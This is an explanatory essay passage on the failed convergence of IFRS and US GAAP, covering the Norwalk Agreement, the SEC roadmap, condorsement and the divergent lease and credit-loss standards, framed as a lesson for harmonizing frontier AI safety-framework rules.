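# The failed convergence of IFRS and US GAAP, and what it shows about harmonizing frontier AI rules

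## What are US GAAP and IFRS, and what would merging them have meant?

Accounting standards are the rules a company follows to prepare its financial statements. They determine what counts as revenue, when a loss must appear, and what value to put on a factory. Two sets dominate the world's capital markets. American companies with publicly traded shares or bonds must use US GAAP, short for generally accepted accounting principles. Most other places use International Financial Reporting Standards, or IFRS, which more than 140 jurisdictions require, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). From 2002 the bodies that write the two sets tried to bring them together, and for some years a full American switch to IFRS looked possible, but it never happened.

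US GAAP and IFRS can give different values for the same office building. Suppose a company buys one for $10 million and expects to use it for 40 years. After ten years it has charged a quarter of the price against profit as depreciation, so its books show the building at $7.5 million, while the market value is $12 million. Under US GAAP the figure stays at $7.5 million. Under IFRS the company may keep that figure or switch to the market value, which adds $4.5 million to shareholders' equity without counting the gain as profit. Switching also raises depreciation over the remaining 30 years from $250,000 to $400,000 a year, so the company reports lower profits even though the revaluation involves no cash.

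The difference goes back to the decades after the Second World War. British, Australian and New Zealand companies could then revalue their property, while American and Canadian companies kept to historical cost, mainly because of the conservative influence of the US securities regulator (Zeff, 2014, *A Evolução do IASC para o IASB e os Desafios Enfrentados*). The international rules allowed both methods.

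Such differences can change how healthy a company looks. When Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, it had to publish a reconciliation, a statement converting its results into US GAAP figures. A profit of 0.6 billion German marks under German rules became a loss of 1.8 billion. Zeff attributes the gap to hidden reserves that the company had apparently released to raise its German profit. The case compares German rules with US GAAP, so it doesn't show how far US GAAP was from IFRS. But it helped to discredit German accounting among investors and pushed other German multinationals towards American or international standards.

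### Who writes the rules, and who makes them binding

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body with full-time members, writes US GAAP. Its rules bind listed companies because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, recognizes them. Federal law lets the SEC prescribe accounting methods, but the agency has long preferred to leave the drafting to private experts. In a policy statement, the SEC (2003) confirmed that companies must follow FASB's standards "unless the Commission directs otherwise". The statement applied new criteria from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which a recognized standard setter must consider how far international convergence is necessary or appropriate in the public interest. The criteria do not require FASB to achieve convergence.

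The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), also private, writes IFRS. These include the board's own standards, the older International Accounting Standards it inherited, and official interpretations, according to RSM's *U.S. GAAP to IFRS Comparisons* (2026). The IASB is part of the IFRS Foundation, whose trustees appoint its members and answer to a monitoring board of public authorities. No single government backs the IASB as the SEC backs FASB. Each jurisdiction decides whether IFRS have legal force there, and for which companies.

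The two bodies' funding differs in the same way. FASB receives fees that federal law imposes on listed companies, while the IFRS Foundation depends heavily on voluntary contributions from governments and businesses, including large accounting firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility*.

So even if the two boards agreed on every line of text, their agreement alone would not move any American company onto IFRS. That decision belongs to the SEC, and the IFRS Foundation's profile of the United States (2025) reports no plan to make the move.

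### Harmonization, convergence, adoption, endorsement and recognition

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing. They describe different arrangements, and each can fail in a different way.

Harmonization is the loosest of them. It means any reduction in the differences between jurisdictions' rules, so it fails only if those differences don't shrink. From 1987, for example, the IASB's predecessor worked to cut the number of alternative treatments its standards allowed, according to FASB's *Comparability in International Accounting Standards* (2020).

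Convergence means changing two sets of rules step by step until they match or nearly match, while both continue to exist. In the mid-1990s, FASB and the IASB's predecessor revised their standards on earnings per share in parallel, with the stated aim of removing the differences between them. Convergence fails when the boards stop while significant differences remain.

FASB and the IASB never quite settled how closely their standards had to match for convergence to count as a success. FASB's *International Accounting Standard Setting* had described the ideal as worldwide use of a single set of standards for both domestic and cross-border reporting. In *What exactly is convergence?*, Pacter (2005), then a director at the IASB, gave a more modest reading of what the boards promised each other in 2002. Pacter took "compatible" standards to mean standards that do not conflict, and thought identical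 wording unrealistic because American rules were so much more detailed. The boards could keep compatible rulebooks indefinitely, whereas a single set would eventually require one of them to give up its own.

Adoption is that last step, in which a jurisdiction replaces its own rules with an outside set. Australia, Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea took over IFRS nearly word for word as their national standards, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Who uses IFRS Standards?* (2018). Adoption has failed if the jurisdiction keeps its own rules, even if the two texts have become very similar.

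Many jurisdictions that use IFRS require endorsement, meaning a domestic body must approve each outside standard before it takes legal effect. The European Union endorsed the international standard on financial instruments but left out a portion of it. By the IFRS Foundation's count, this "carve-out" affected fewer than two dozen banks among some 8,000 companies, so accounts remained largely comparable. It also showed that the EU could use IFRS and keep final authority over which rules applied there. Endorsement stops working when a jurisdiction rejects or changes so much that its version becomes a different rulebook.

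Under recognition, a regulator accepts compliance with another jurisdiction's rules in place of its own, and neither set of rules changes. Since a 2007 rule change, the SEC has accepted IFRS statements from foreign private issuers without reconciliation to US GAAP. These issuers are non-American companies that qualify for special SEC rules when their securities trade in the United States. A regulator can also withdraw recognition. In September 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins warned that the agency might have to review the 2007 decision if the IASB lacked full and stable funding (Thomson Reuters, 2025).

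Whether the effort failed depends on which goal is meant. Adoption clearly failed, since the United States did not adopt IFRS. Convergence was partly achieved, and recognition took effect.

### From the committee of 1973 to the board of 2001

Investment across borders grew quickly after the Second World War, and more people wanted to compare companies from different countries. In 1962, accountants from around the world met in New York, where many called for international standards. Henry Benson, a senior British accountant, led the founding of the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) by accountancy bodies from nine countries on June 29, 1973. FASB began work two days later.

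The committee was weak by design. Its members had other jobs and met three or four times a year. They promised only their "best efforts" to promote its standards at home, and passing a standard required a three-quarters majority. Many delegations defended their own countries' practices, so the standards tended to permit several methods, which is why both ways of valuing a building survived. According to Pacter, after 28 years all nine founding countries still had their own national rules, and only one permitted domestic companies to use the committee's standards. Some other countries, mostly smaller ones, stopped writing their own rules and adopted the international ones.

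FASB paid the IASC little attention at first, but the SEC was friendlier. In December 1974 the IASC proposed that industrial groups include their banking, insurance and finance subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, which American practice did not require. The SEC's chief accountant announced that the agency would change its rules to match unless FASB issued a contrary standard. FASB's chairman protested that the move "could seriously undermine" the young board (Kirsch 2012, *Evolution of the relationship between the U.S. financial accounting standards*). The IASC then softened its final standard, which ended the quarrel. As early as 1975, the SEC was willing to take ideas from abroad, and FASB saw this as a threat to its own standing.

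By the 1990s the committee wanted securities regulators to accept its standards for cross-border listings, so that multinationals could raise capital in many markets with one set of accounts. The SEC was the regulator that mattered most. In 1996 it said that once the IASC had completed a core set of high-quality standards, it would "consider" letting foreign issuers use them, but it made no such offer to American companies.

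The committee's leaders also came to believe that the SEC would never trust a part-time body, and in the late 1990s they began redesigning it. The European Commission favored a board of 27 part-time members with a full-time chairman, chosen to represent different regions. The SEC wanted a small, full-time, independent board of technical experts, much like FASB. According to an internal IASC paper quoted by Kirsch, the SEC had threatened to encourage a rival standard setter if the proposals did not satisfy it. In September 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, set out its demands in a letter. Two months later the IASC's board voted unanimously, though Zeff says reluctantly, for a structure along those lines, because its members could not imagine a global standard setter without the support of the country with the largest capital market.

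SEC chairman Arthur Levitt then led the committee that chose the first trustees. The new board, the IASB, started work in 2001 with 14 members, five of them from the United States. Continental Europeans noticed that these five, together with the two British members, the Canadian and the Australian, held nine votes, one more than a simple majority.

The United States by and large got the board it had asked for, so it is hard to argue that it stayed outside IFRS because others had built the institution without it. But it had never promised to use the board's rules at home. The European Union made the larger commitment. In June 2000 the European Commission surprised most observers by proposing that all EU listed companies use the international standards in their consolidated accounts by 2005, and the proposal became law in 2002. That autumn, FASB and the IASB agreed in the Norwalk Agreement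 to work towards convergence.

### Network benefits, path dependence and lock-in

A network benefit is what a user of a standard gains because others use it too. An analyst who has learned IFRS can read accounts from any country that applies them, and the skill becomes more useful with each country that adopts them. People reading foreign companies' accounts at the SEC missed out on this benefit because those companies had no common standard. By the end of 2003, according to Pacter, 1,232 foreign companies from 57 countries had registered with the SEC, and they were submitting accounts under around 50 national rulebooks.

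Path dependence, however, makes existing rules hard to replace, because earlier choices create costs and interests that influence later ones. Gelter (2020), in *Accounting and Convergence in Corporate Governance*, distinguishes economic path dependence, in which groups that profit from the current rules lobby to keep them, from doctrinal path dependence, in which lawyers and judges keep using familiar concepts and a new rule would disturb a large body of law that rests on the old one. Gelter suspects that the doctrinal kind often has economic causes. A professional who has spent twenty years mastering a rulebook has an advantage over newcomers and would lose it if the rulebook were replaced.

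Lock-in is the extreme case of path dependence, where a rule persists because switching away from it is too burdensome, even if a better one is available. Weaker forms of path dependence may only slow a change down.

Evidence that rules are hard to change doesn't show that they will converge, because jurisdictions can be locked into different rules. Strong network benefits would make the common standard very hard to leave, but if path dependence dominates, each large jurisdiction may be stuck with its own rules, and the common standard never becomes universal. Gelter uses path dependence to explain why American and international accounting stayed apart.

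### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several jurisdictions now require them to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. These requirements are similar, and some people expect that similarity to make this style of regulation hard to abandon. They think a developer active in several markets will want to write one framework for all of them, other legislatures will copy a rule that companies already follow, and a government that later wants something different will have to disrupt everyone who has organized their work around the existing rules. Accounting is a useful test of whether similar AI rules must become fixed, or whether large jurisdictions can keep diverging if they are willing to accept the disadvantages. A common set of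 accounting rules offered large gains and had powerful backers, but the United States still kept its own system.

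## How did the convergence project work, and how close did it come?

FASB and the IASB agreed to converge their rules in September 2002, less than a year after Enron collapsed. Enron had used partnerships to keep debts off its balance sheet, and the scandal brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and damaged the reputation of US GAAP. Critics argued that American rules relied too heavily on detailed tests with numerical cut-offs, so companies could design transactions to just pass them. The international standards relied more on broad principles. Sullivan's *The Rise and Stall the U.S. GAAP and IFRS Convergence Movement* links the appeal of this principles-based approach partly to the Andersen affair.

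Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who led the IASB's trustees, rejected the idea that US GAAP should be the de facto global standard. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he was delighted that the American authorities seemed sympathetic to a search for common principles. Robert Herz became FASB's chairman in July 2002, and one of his first acts was to push for an agreement with the IASB, according to CFO magazine.

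The European Union had just passed its law on IFRS in July 2002, which gave the IASB a large group of users. Until the law took effect in 2005, each member state generally set its own rules, and some let domestic companies use US GAAP, according to the SEC's *Roadmap for the Potential Use of Financial Statements* (2008). Most listed European companies switched to IFRS in 2005 and the rest in 2007.

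### What the boards promised each other

The boards met in Norwalk, Connecticut, on September 18, 2002. In FASB and IASB's *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002), they pledged their best efforts to make their existing standards "fully compatible as soon as is practicable" and to coordinate future work so that the standards stayed compatible. They undertook to:

- remove a variety of individual differences through a short-term project;
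- deal with the differences still left on January 1, 2005 through larger projects that both boards would take up at the same time;
- continue the joint projects they had already begun;
- encourage the bodies that interpret their standards to coordinate.

The 2005 date reflected the coming switch to IFRS in Europe and elsewhere. The SEC and the European Commission welcomed the agreement (IAS Plus, *IASB and FASB agreement on convergence*, 2002). But the boards set no date for finishing, and their promise of "best efforts" was the same one the members of the old international committee had made in 1973.

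### How the machinery worked

The boards increased their joint meetings from one a year to two, one in London and one in Norwalk, according to *Relations with the US*. Their work then followed two tracks.

On the short-term track, one board usually moved towards a rule that the other already had. For example, US GAAP required companies that borrowed money to build a factory to add the interest to the factory's cost, while IFRS let them charge it against profit at once instead. The IASB removed that option and aligned its rules on segment reporting, the breakdown of results by line of business, with the American ones. FASB moved towards the IFRS treatment of research and development acquired in a takeover, and it gave companies the option to carry certain financial items at market value.

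The second track covered subjects on which neither board much liked its own rules. In their memorandum of February 27, 2006, *A Roadmap for Convergence between IFRSs and US GAAP*, the FASB and IASB agreed that removing differences between two weak standards was a poor use of their time and that they would write a new common standard instead. This made the project much more ambitious. The boards could remove a single difference by choosing between two existing answers, but for a new standard on leases or revenue they had to agree on what good accounting would look like and then persuade companies and investors on both sides of the Atlantic.

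The memorandum listed 11 areas for this joint work. The goals for 2008 were modest because the boards knew they could not finish most of the projects by then. In several areas they promised only to publish a document for consultation. In September 2008 the boards reviewed their progress in *Completing the February 2006 Memorandum of Understanding* (FASB and IASB, 2008) and set 2011 as the target for most of the unfinished work. Progress was uneven, as seven of the areas show.

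| Area | Goal for 2008, set in 2006 | Position in September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Business combinations | Issue converged standards | Done: FASB issued its text in 2007, the IASB in 2008 |
| Fair value measurement | Issue converged guidance | FASB had finished in 2006; the IASB aimed for 2010 |
| Consolidations (which entities belong in a group's accounts) | Work towards converged standards as a high priority | The boards were drafting separately, for completion in 2009–2010 |
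| Revenue recognition | Publish a consultation document | Still under discussion; target 2011 |
| Leases | Decide whether to start a project | Project started; target 2011 |
| Financial instruments | Publish a consultation document | Consultation published; no completion date |
| Intangible assets | Decide whether to start a project | The boards decided in 2007 not to start one |

### Where the boards could part

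Each board voted on every standard separately and published its own text. Neither had to follow the other, and none of the three documents they signed between 2002 and 2008 provided a way to settle disagreements. If the boards still disagreed after discussing an issue together, each could vote for the answer it preferred without breaking its promise to use its best efforts.

The two boards could also vote on a standard years apart. FASB completed its fair value measurement standard in 2006, and the IASB was still deliberating two years later. FASB planned to review its standard in light of the IASB's conclusions, so even a completed standard might be reopened. Because each board could still amend its own standards, a common standard would stay common only if both boards kept their versions aligned.

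Emergencies made the two boards more likely to act separately. During the credit crisis, investors discovered that banks had large exposures to vehicles outside their balance sheets. The boards responded by separately revising their rules on consolidation and on derecognition (when a company may remove an asset, such as a loan, from its books), intending to develop a common approach later. That was a reasonable way to respond quickly, but it meant both boards were introducing new rules before they had agreed on common ones.

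The prospect that the US might adopt IFRS also slowed convergence, because it gave FASB less reason to change American rules piece by piece. In 2008 FASB decided to review its short-term projects because some or all American companies might soon move to IFRS. It put off deciding whether to adopt the international rules on income taxes, investment property, and research and development.

### Who wanted a single standard

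European companies listed in New York had the most immediate grievance, because they had to convert their results into US GAAP, which cost some of them millions of dollars a year. Sullivan says that this expense and the cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led many to leave American exchanges. The 2006 memorandum therefore tied the boards' work to ending this reconciliation requirement by 2009. The boards had to show "measurable progress", and they chose their projects after consulting the SEC's staff and the European Commission. In 2007, the SEC dropped the requirement for companies using the IASB's standards. These companies could then use IFRS in New York whatever rules American companies followed, so they probably had less reason to press for further change.

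Multinationals and audit firms wanted the same rules everywhere. The IASB's chairman, David Tweedie, argued in *Global accounting standards for all* that a common financial language lowers the cost of capital and spares companies from reconciling the accounts of their subsidiaries. The large audit firms worked in both systems, and Turley, speaking for one of them in Accountancy Age's *Big Four firm backs G20 accounting stance* (2009), called a single set of standards "imperative".

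Audit firms also stood to earn fees from a conversion. Paul Beswick, the SEC's deputy chief accountant, later complained that some of their advertising presented the switch as painful and implied that no company could manage it without outside help. The firms risked frightening the companies whose support they needed by stressing how difficult the change would be.

US residents' holdings of foreign shares also rose, from about $200 billion in 1990 to $4.3 trillion in 2006, according to the SEC. The agency reasoned that these investors would increasingly have to read IFRS accounts whatever it decided for American companies.

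### The roadmap of 2008

In August 2007 the SEC asked the public whether American companies should be allowed to use IFRS, and it received more than 80 letters. *SEC proposes roadmap for IFRS adoption in the US* (2008) described strong support for requiring IFRS, not just allowing it. The SEC's own summary described more mixed views. Many respondents favored allowing IFRS, some wanted to require it for everyone, and others preferred to keep US GAAP and continue converging.

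The SEC commissioners voted on August 27, 2008 to publish a roadmap for using IFRS, but the text did not appear until November 14. Lehman Brothers failed during the delay, which Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Roadmap Towards Using IFRS* (2008) called unusually long.

The roadmap contained seven "milestones". Four called for improvements in the standards, the accountability and funding of the foundation behind the IASB, the technology for publishing IFRS accounts as machine-readable data, and accounting education. The other three concerned limited early use, the timing of future rules, and how a compulsory switch would take place. In 2011 the SEC would decide whether to require IFRS from 2014.

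A few large American companies could have adopted IFRS sooner, for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2009. To qualify, a company had to be among the world's largest in its industry, and the industry had to use IFRS more than any other set of standards.

The SEC counted about 113 countries that required or permitted IFRS for domestic listed companies, but said this number alone would not determine its decision. It would also consider whether companies in those countries applied the standards consistently and whether governments had altered them. In a footnote, it raised the possibility that FASB would continue to exist after the switch and incorporate IFRS into US GAAP, an idea SEC staff developed two years later.

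### The G20 sets deadlines

The day after the roadmap appeared, leaders of the G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies, met in Washington to discuss the financial crisis. Their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) called on accounting bodies to "work intensively toward the objective of creating a single high-quality global standard". The leaders listed this as a medium-term action, but they wanted better guidance on valuing complex securities and significant progress on the rules for off-balance-sheet vehicles by March 31, 2009. They were therefore asking for a common standard and quick changes at the same time, when the boards were already working separately on some of the urgent rules to move faster.

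G20 leaders repeated the call for a single set of standards in London in April 2009, as the Journal of Accountancy reported. In Pittsburgh that September, they added a deadline, calling on the boards to "redouble their efforts" and complete convergence by June 2011, according to Kokotsis in *The G20 Pittsburgh Summit Commitments*. The date matched the boards' own plan to finish most projects in 2011. At the end of October, the boards agreed to intensify their work, according to *FASB, IASB recommit to IFRS MoU*.

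The deadline soon slipped. The boards were publishing so many complicated proposals that companies and investors struggled to respond, and in June 2010 the G20 appeared to accept an extension to the end of 2011, the Journal of Accountancy reported. G20 leaders repeated the new date in Seoul that November, according to IAS Plus' *G20 reiterates support for global accounting standards* (2010). Nearly three years later they were still urging the boards to finish, this time before the end of 2013, according to IAS Plus' *G20 continues calls for convergence* (2013).

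The G20 could draw attention to the project but could not make either board vote for anything. In Pittsburgh, its leaders called on the standard setters to pursue the goal within their "independent standard setting process", although only the SEC could move American companies to IFRS.

### The work plan of 2010

By February 2010 the SEC had received more than 200 letters on its roadmap. Respondents widely supported a single set of global standards but disagreed about the plan for getting there. The SEC's *Commission Statement in Support of Convergence and Global Accounting Standards* (2010) reported that large multinationals and the accounting profession generally saw IFRS as the best candidate, while many investor groups thought it was too early to tell. Other respondents, including McDonald's, saw little business case for switching, because US GAAP was already accepted worldwide and not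 every American company raised money abroad.

The SEC reaffirmed its commitment to global standards and named IFRS as best positioned to become that set for the American market. It then told its staff to study six subjects:

- whether IFRS were complete enough and companies applied them consistently;
- whether the IASB was independent;
- whether investors understood IFRS;
- which other American regulations depended on US GAAP;
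- what a switch would mean for companies large and small;
- whether accountants, auditors and teachers were ready.

The commissioners still expected to be able to decide in 2011. But companies had asked for four to five years to prepare, so the SEC pushed back the likely first use of IFRS from 2014 to about 2015 or 2016. It also withdrew the proposal to allow early use. Critics had warned that two systems would make American companies harder to compare, and that companies might pick whichever rules flattered their results.

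Supporters of IFRS concentrated on the goal. In a speech, SEC Commissioner Elisse Walter (2010) endorsed "one global set of high-quality accounting standards — and by that, I mean IFRS". In *CAQ Reacts to SEC's IFRS Plan* (2010), the Center for Audit Quality, an auditors' group, welcomed the SEC's support for IFRS as the single set. Langton (2010), in *SEC decision on IFRS to wait until 2011*, reported that Barry Melancon, the head of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, asked for a firm date and hoped to see global standards in 2015. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro was more guarded, saying in the SEC's announcement that supporting the goal was "only the beginning of the discussion, not the end".

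### Condorsement

The staff found that very few jurisdictions let the IASB's standards take effect without some domestic review. Beswick (2010), in *Remarks before the 2010 AICPA National Conference*, said that most countries either moved their own standards towards IFRS or endorsed international standards one by one, and suggested that the United States could do something in between. Beswick called this "condorsement", admitted making up the word, and stressed that it was only an idea. The accounting historian Stephen Zeff (2011), in *Comment on the Securities and Exchange Commission’s Staff Paper*, called the term "wholly inappropriate".

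SEC staff gave details in May 2011 in the *Work Plan for the Consideration of Incorporating International Financial Reporting Standards*. US GAAP would keep its name and legal status, and FASB would replace its contents over perhaps five to seven years. At the end, a company that complied with US GAAP should also be able to state that it complied with IFRS as issued by the IASB.

During the transition, FASB would sort the international standards into three groups: those the joint projects covered, those the IASB was otherwise planning to revise, and everything else. This would help companies avoid adopting an international rule shortly before the IASB replaced it. Where possible, companies would apply new rules only to future transactions. Beswick had argued that a single switchover date would cost too much, especially for small companies, given that the two systems often shared objectives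 and differed mainly in how companies applied them.

After the transition, FASB would help the IASB develop new standards and then decide whether each one served the public interest and protected investors. If a standard did, FASB would incorporate it in full. If not, FASB could change it, keep the American rule or look for another solution. FASB could also require extra disclosures, write rules where IFRS had none, or choose which method American companies would use when IFRS allowed several.

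The last of these powers would have let FASB require every American company to keep buildings like the one in the earlier example at depreciated cost, and those companies would still have complied with IFRS. A more serious departure would have broken that compliance. The staff accepted that FASB's changes could produce an American "flavor" of IFRS, but expected such changes to be rare.

On paper, the United States would have kept more discretion than the European Union. As the staff understood it, EU law allowed the European Commission to leave out part of an international standard but not to rewrite it, whereas FASB could have done both. The United States would still have given up substantial control, because FASB would no longer have written most new American accounting rules and the SEC would have had less direct oversight of the board that did.

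### Why people expected adoption

According to a World Accounting Report editorial, many people had expected since around the time of the Norwalk Agreement that the SEC might let domestic companies use IFRS. By 2011 they had better reasons to expect it. The SEC had accepted IFRS accounts from foreign companies without conversion, and Commissioner Kathleen Casey argued that in doing so it had already judged the standards to be of high quality, as the IFRS Foundation (2012) noted. Canada was moving to IFRS, and the G20 kept asking for a single standard. The SEC had named its preferred candidate and a year for deciding, and its staff could offer condorsement as an answer to those who feared losing national control.

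But none of this committed the SEC to anything. The only rule changes in the roadmap concerned early use, and the agency had withdrawn them. The 2011 paper carried a notice that the commissioners had expressed no view on it, and the staff did not describe condorsement as their preferred approach. The boards' June 2011 deadline was not firm either, since Beswick had said in 2010 that they should take longer if they needed to. The project came close in that officials had a workable plan, but the commissioners never voted on whether to require IFRS.

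The SEC did not make the decision in 2011, the year set for it. That December, its staff were still drafting their final report, which they hoped to release in 2012, and the boards had not finished their joint projects.

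## Which accounting rules converged, and which stayed different?

FASB and the IASB wrote nearly identical rules for takeovers, measuring market value and revenue. On leases, they agreed on what belongs on the balance sheet but not on how companies should charge the cost against profit. They spent years looking for a common standard on credit losses and on insurance, but then wrote different rules.

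| Subject | IASB issued its rules | FASB issued its rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business combinations | 2008 | 2007 | Nearly the same |
| Fair value measurement | 2011 | 2006, revised 2011 | Nearly the same |
| Revenue | May 2014 | May 2014 | Nearly the same |
| Leases | January 2016 | February 2016 | Similar liabilities, different expenses |
| Credit losses | July 2014 | June 2016 | Separate models |
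| Insurance | 2017 | 2018 | Separate models |

### Takeovers and market values

When one company gains control of another, both IFRS and US GAAP require the buyer to record the acquired assets and liabilities at fair value, with limited exceptions. The buyer records anything it paid above their net value as goodwill. The audit firm EY's guide, *US GAAP versus IFRS Accounting Standards* (2026), describes the two standards on these acquisitions as "largely converged" but lists several differences in the details.

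One remaining difference affects purchases of less than the whole company. Suppose a buyer pays $80 million for 80% of a business with identifiable net assets worth $60 million, and the other shareholders' 20% has a market value of $20 million. Under US GAAP, the buyer records the outside stake at $20 million, which makes goodwill $40 million. Under IFRS, it may do the same, or it may record the outside stake as 20% of the identifiable net assets, which is $12 million and reduces goodwill to $32 million. A company using IFRS can therefore match US practice if it wants to.

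Both sets of rules also define fair value as the price a company would receive for selling an asset or pay to transfer a liability. The IASB followed FASB's approach in 2011, and FASB revised its text that year to bring the wording of the two closer.

Some differences remain here too. Suppose a bank pays $10 million for a complex derivative that its own model values at $11 million. According to EY, US GAAP can require the bank to record the $1 million gain immediately, even if the model relies on the bank's own assumptions, as long as the bank has evidence for the gap. Under IFRS, the bank can do so only if the value comes from a quoted price for an identical item or from a model that uses only observable market data.

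IFRS and US GAAP share a definition of fair value but differ on when companies should use it, so they can still give different values for the same office building.

### Revenue

The boards converged most successfully on revenue, partly because neither wanted to defend its old rules. The IASB (2014) described the international requirements as lacking detail and the American ones as overly prescriptive and, in places, conflicting. FM magazine's *FASB, IASB release historic revenue recognition standard* cited an estimate that more than 200 pieces of US accounting literature covered revenue, many specific to one industry. Companies in different industries could therefore account differently for economically similar sales.

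The boards issued the new standard together in May 2014, after receiving more than 1,500 comment letters over the life of the project. A company now records revenue as it transfers goods or services to a customer, in the amount it expects to receive in exchange. It works through five steps:

1. identify the contract;
2. identify the separate promises in it;
3. determine the total price;
4. divide that price among the promises;
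5. record each part as revenue when, or as, the company fulfills the promise.

A phone company might offer a "free" handset with a two-year plan at $50 a month, or $1,200 in total. It sells the handset alone for $300 and the service alone for $1,200. The handset accounts for a fifth of the combined $1,500, so the company assigns it a fifth of the contract price. It records $240 of revenue when it hands over the phone and $40 a month for the service. Under the older rules, many phone companies recorded little or nothing for the handset.

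With the change, American companies got a single framework in place of a patchwork of rules, and companies using IFRS got guidance on questions their old standards had barely addressed.

Even so, companies soon had trouble with the standard. By February 2015 they were struggling to apply it to licenses of intellectual property and to decide which promises in a contract were separate. FM magazine's *Standard-setters to propose clarifying revenue recognition guidance* (2015) reported that the boards had agreed to propose clarifications. The boards also postponed the start by a year, to 2018 for most listed companies. In 2016 each board issued its own amendments, and FASB's went further. For example, FASB let companies treat shipping as part of the sale even if it happens after the customer gains control of the goods, whereas IFRS offers no such choice. The differences are small, but they appeared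 before most companies had begun using the common standard.

### Leases

Under the old lease rules, a company could rent a fleet of aircraft for ten years and show neither the aircraft nor the promised payments on its balance sheet. It had to report a lease there only if the lease closely resembled a purchase. Accountants called these finance leases under IFRS and capital leases under US GAAP, and called the rest operating leases. The IASB's *IFRS 16 Leases Effects Analysis* (2016) cites a 2005 SEC estimate that American public companies might have about $1.25 trillion of leases off their balance sheets.

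The boards took up lease accounting in 2006 and agreed early on that nearly all leases should appear on the balance sheet, but they had more trouble deciding how companies should record the expense. In 2010 they proposed one treatment for every lease, and in 2013 they proposed two, one mainly for equipment and vehicles and the other mainly for property. Companies' responses to the second proposal were overwhelmingly negative, according to FM magazine's *No easy answers in key leases standard debate* (2014).

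In March 2014, the IASB and FASB voted for different ways for tenants to record lease expenses. The IASB chose a single treatment because it regards every lease as giving the tenant a right to use something and a loan to pay for it. The tenant therefore records depreciation on the right and interest on the loan. FASB kept that treatment for leases that resemble purchases and let companies record the same total expense each year for other leases.

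Consider a company that rents a machine for three years, pays $100,000 at the end of each year, and could borrow at 5%. To find the liability, it works out what the payments are worth today:

100,000 ÷ 1.05 + 100,000 ÷ 1.05² + 100,000 ÷ 1.05³ ≈ 272,325

Under both standards, the company records a liability of $272,325 and, assuming no other costs, an asset of the same amount. Under IFRS 16, the international standard, it depreciates the asset by $90,775 a year. It also records interest, which starts at 5% of $272,325, or $13,616, and falls as the company pays down the debt. If the deal counts as an operating lease under US GAAP, the company records a single expense of $100,000 a year.

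| Year | IFRS depreciation | IFRS interest | IFRS total | US operating lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90,775 | $13,616 | $104,391 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $90,775 | $9,297 | $100,072 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $90,775 | $4,762 | $95,537 | $100,000 |
| Total | $272,325 | $27,675 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Under US GAAP, the company keeps its lease expense the same each year by writing off the lease asset more slowly at first than it would under IFRS. After one year the asset stands at $185,941 under US GAAP and $181,550 under IFRS, so equity before tax is $4,391 higher under US GAAP.

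These timing differences largely disappear in a company with many leases. If it starts one such lease every year and always has three running, its annual expense is $300,000 under either standard. The IASB's *Leases* (2015) described a test on 50 property leases with varied terms and start dates, in which the new method changed the annual expense by about 1%.

Differences in presentation don't average out. Analysts and lenders often use EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). Under IFRS the machine's cost is all depreciation and interest, so none of it reduces EBITDA, while under US GAAP the whole $100,000 does. If the company earns $500,000 before any lease costs, its EBITDA is $500,000 under IFRS and $400,000 under US GAAP. The opening lease liability is then about 0.54 times EBITDA under IFRS and 0.68 times under US GAAP, although the company owes the same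 money. In the first year's cash flow statement, a company using IFRS reports $86,384 of the payment as repayment of debt, while a company using US GAAP reports the full payment as an operating outflow.

The boards disagreed partly about how much disruption a better rule could justify. FASB member Daryl Buck favored the dual approach as the least disruptive way to get the liabilities recorded, according to FM magazine. The IASB's chairman, Hans Hoogervorst, thought compromise had made the 2013 proposal easier to attack, because opponents of any change could point to its conceptual weakness. He wanted the final rule to be "as conceptually sound as possible".

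*FASB and IASB Take Divergent Paths on Key Aspects of Lease Accounting* (2014), by the audit firm KPMG, noted that the boards had identified no differences between American and foreign leases that would justify separate rules. It warned that companies with many leases might become harder to compare across the two systems than before. The old rules had classified leases in similar ways and produced similar expenses. The joint project brought trillions of dollars of obligations onto balance sheets worldwide, but it also created a difference in reported profit that had hardly existed before.

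The IASB was less worried about the differences. It expected them not to affect borrowing costs, because lenders and rating agencies would look at the liabilities, which companies measure almost identically under both standards. The board made this forecast while explaining its own decision, before companies had to apply either standard.

### Credit losses

The boards also started from similar rules on bad loans. Under both systems, a bank could record a loss only when it had objective evidence that the loss had already occurred. After the financial crisis, critics said this "incurred-loss" approach had stopped banks from setting aside money for defaults they could see coming. The rule was important because loans typically make up 60–70% of a bank's assets, according to *Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for Impairment of Financial Instruments* (Hashim, Li and O'Hanlon, 2016).

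Both boards decided that banks should record expected losses, and they agreed fairly easily that banks should estimate them from past experience, current conditions and reasonable forecasts. They disagreed about when the losses should reduce profit.

In 2009 the IASB proposed that, when making a loan, banks estimate the expected losses and spread them over the loan's life. It reasoned that banks charge extra interest to cover likely defaults, so they should record the losses in the same years as the interest. In 2010 FASB proposed that banks record all expected losses immediately, so that they would have enough set aside before a downturn.

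Immediate recognition can make a bank report a loss on a fairly priced loan on the day it lends the money. O'Hanlon, Hashim and Li (2018), in *Accounting for credit losses*, gave the example of a bank that lends 1,000 for two years at 10% and expects defaults to reduce its return to 8%. The loans are worth 1,000, because the 10% rate already compensates for the defaults. If the bank deducts the expected losses at once and still discounts at 10%, it arguably counts the defaults twice, valuing the loans at 965.62 and reporting a loss of 34.38.

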